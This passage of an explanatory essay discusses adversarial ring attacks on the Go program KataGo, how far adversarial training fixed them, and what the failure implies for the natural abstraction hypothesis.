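None of these announcements reports a test against an adversary trained to attack the new networks, and no one appears to have published such a test since Tseng and colleagues. Nobody knows how often a new ring attack would beat the current KataGo. Its higher rating doesn't answer this, because the rating comes from games against other KataGo networks, which aren't trained specifically to trap its rings. The switch to a transformer offers little reassurance, because the only transformer tested against an adversary retrained to beat it lost most of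 its games. The current networks do have the advantage of much more training on ring positions. The most reasonable guess is that a new attack would take more work than in 2024 but would still succeed, at least when KataGo searches little.

### Natural abstractions

The failure also started an argument about the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts because the world favours some concepts over others. On a strong version of this view, natural concepts act as attractors, so a learner won't settle on a concept that is close to that of a tree, for example, but slightly different.

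In the discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, one commenter argued that KataGo is evidence against this version. The argument goes like this:

1. If a concept is natural in this sense, any capable learner should converge on it and not on a close imitation.
2. Liberties are about as clear a concept as one could ask for, in a game with very simple rules.
3. KataGo learned something that agrees with liberties almost everywhere in normal play but differs on rings.
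4. The difference is large enough for much weaker players to win games with it.

So at least one very capable system settled on a close imitation of a concept that should have been natural.

Step 3 relies on Wu's unconfirmed hypothesis, but the argument would work nearly as well with eyes, or with the general idea of a group being in danger. Tseng and colleagues make a similar criticism without mentioning natural abstractions. They write that leading Go programs fail to represent circular shapes, a feature that amateurs easily learn, even after training on many examples in which it decides the game.

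One reply was that a network could learn either of two simple concepts: the set of all empty points next to the group, or a running total that each stone passes on to the next. The set is more elegant to a mathematician, but the total is easier to compute because it doesn't require remembering which points have already been counted. Programmers make the same mistake when their code follows connections from point to point without marking where it has been. Such code works until the connections form a loop. Since normal games rarely reveal the difference, even a slight advantage in ease of learning could decide which concept a network learns.

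Another commenter accepted that KataGo weakens the hypothesis but thought the network had almost learned the natural concept. On this view, the failures are like adversarial examples in image recognition, and training a network to resist attacks should bring it closer to the real concept. The evidence supports this only in part. Training on rings corrected most of KataGo's judgements, but after nine rounds of attack and defence it still had trouble with rings that a person would consider much like the earlier ones. If it had been approaching the general concept, it should have handled each new kind of ring better than the last.

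The comparison with human beginners is also less fair than it looks. Someone tells beginners the definition of a liberty, which applies to rings as well as to any other group, so they don't have to work it out from millions of games. KataGo's input marks stones with exactly one, two or three liberties, but the network is never given the definition and has to learn from examples how to judge groups with more. People are also often wrong at first about the two-headed dragon, where the definition doesn't immediately give the answer, but they learn much faster once someone explains it.

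The strong version of the hypothesis is hard to defend after this, since it implies that tens of millions of games would correct a concept that is only nearly right. A weaker version, in which learners converge on a concept wherever their experience distinguishes it from the alternatives, fits KataGo well. It would also explain why the separately trained networks of KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo all misjudge rings in the same way, and why a transformer does too. These networks converged on a concept that differs from the human one in positions they almost never saw.
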